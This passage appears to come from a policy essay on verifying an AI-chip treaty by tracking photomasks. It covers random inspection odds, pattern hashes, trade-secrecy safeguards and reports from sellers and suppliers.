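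Random checks could enforce this at declared fabs. Suppose a fab stores 2,000 masks, 90 of which are unregistered. An inspector who picks 50 plates at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 90:

chance = 1 − (1,910 ÷ 2,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

Checking masks at the fab is better than checking them at the mask shop, because each mask spends only a few days at the shop but stays at the fab long enough to be inspected without a special rule. Baker suggests that data centers hold AI chips for a minimum period before shipping them, to give inspectors time to sample them. A mask shop could hold masks in the same way, but a one-day hold would double the delivery time of a 24-hour order.

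The calculation assumes that the company leaves the secret masks in the main store. It could keep all 90 in a locked room or a parked van, so inspectors would also need the building plans and visits at short notice. Sampling at declared fabs can't find a mask that has gone to a hidden fab. To detect such masks, inspectors would have to compare the register with the shop's writer hours and blanks.

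The register would considerably weaken trade secrecy by showing when each company was preparing a new product and how many layers it had. Code numbers could replace the names of designs, and the law could punish officials who disclosed entries. Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (1994) provides for both a register of permits and notifications and a duty of secrecy. Companies could fairly object that a database covering the whole chip industry would attract spies regardless of the law. Each country could keep its own entries and give the treaty body only a tamper-proof summary, which inspectors could check against the originals during a visit. That would limit the damage from a single leak but leave more control with the governments under inspection.

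### Matching a mask to its declared design

A register entry could be false, so inspectors would need a way to check what is on the plate. A company could file a hash of the pattern data for each layer. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody can reconstruct the pattern from it. The check would then go like this:

1. Before writing a mask, the shop files the hash of the final pattern data, after optical proximity correction has changed the shapes.
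2. An inspector later chooses a mask at the fab and reads its serial number.
3. A mask inspection machine compares the plate with the company's data file while the inspector watches.
4. The inspector's own computer calculates the hash of that file and compares it with the register.

The inspector never needs to see the circuit. The weak point is the machine in step 3, which belongs to the company and could report a false match. Inspectors could test it with a plate of their own that contains deliberate errors.

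The American patent *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask* (2024), by Karve, Muthinti and colleagues, describes how a customer could find out whether an outside chipmaker had used the wrong mask, altered the right one, or replaced it. The method relies on an honest customer who knows which mask should be there. Under a treaty, however, the customer, the mask shop and the fab might all be working together to make a secret AI chip, and the fingerprint would then confirm only that the fab had used the mask they intended.

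A hash has the same limit. It proves that the plate matches the file, but a company could label an AI chip's file as a car chip's. If a foundry has an outside customer, the verifier can ask that customer for the hash of its original design. The correction step makes the mask file differ from the design file, so somebody would have to repeat the correction with the foundry's recipe to confirm that one came from the other. A company like Intel usually has no outside customer, so both files come from the same management, and the verifier would have to examine the pattern itself.

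Companies have good reason to resist giving inspectors all their masks. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) warns that a foundry with a chip's whole layout can reverse-engineer it effortlessly, and an inspector with all the masks would be in the same position. Split manufacturing divides production between a trusted plant and an untrusted one that never has the full layout. Inspectors could likewise look at only a few layers. A layer of transistors without its wiring would still show the size of the chip and its large repeated blocks. Withholding the wiring would not entirely protect the design, because an expert can sometimes guess part of what is missing.

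Software could reduce the exposure further. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that rival states verify together and use for computations on confidential data. A company could send its mask patterns there, and a program that both sides had inspected would report only whether the chip resembled an AI processor. Nobody appears to have built such a system for masks. The company would also have to trust the data center with its most valuable files, and some companies would surely prefer to run the program on a sealed computer in their own shop. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where several of these researchers work, accepts that a scheme suited to road traffic figures may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Such a scheme may therefore suit mask counts but be impractical for the patterns of a leading processor, which are closer in sensitivity to the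 formula.

### Reports from sellers

Merchants could report the type, date and delivery address of each mask shipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention already controls transfers of listed chemicals and requires yearly declarations from its members, according to a WTO account of international export rules. Yearly reports would be too slow for masks, since a fab could receive a set in January and print with it for months before the verifier heard of it. Monthly reports would be more useful, with an immediate report for any large set of critical masks.

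The buyers would object that even a bare list reveals their plans. If a small company that makes one product a year suddenly received 80 masks, a rival who saw the list could guess that a launch was near. Sellers could send the reports only to the treaty body, which could publish totals for each region after a delay. That would protect the companies from one another fairly well, but it would do less to reassure a company that suspected the inspectors of working for a rival government.

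For a captive shop, the treaty would have to treat a mask's move to the fab as a sale. The shop would report the transfer, and the fab would separately report that the mask had arrived. Because both reports come from one company, a match between them proves little, so suppliers would have to provide outside evidence. Blank makers would report how many plates they had delivered, and toolmakers would report sales, repairs and moves of mask writers. These reports show a shop's capacity but not its designs, so they should be the easiest for a secretive chipmaker to accept. The treaty would also have to cover resold machines and any blanks that a chipmaker made for itself, or a company could use them to avoid the supplier reports.
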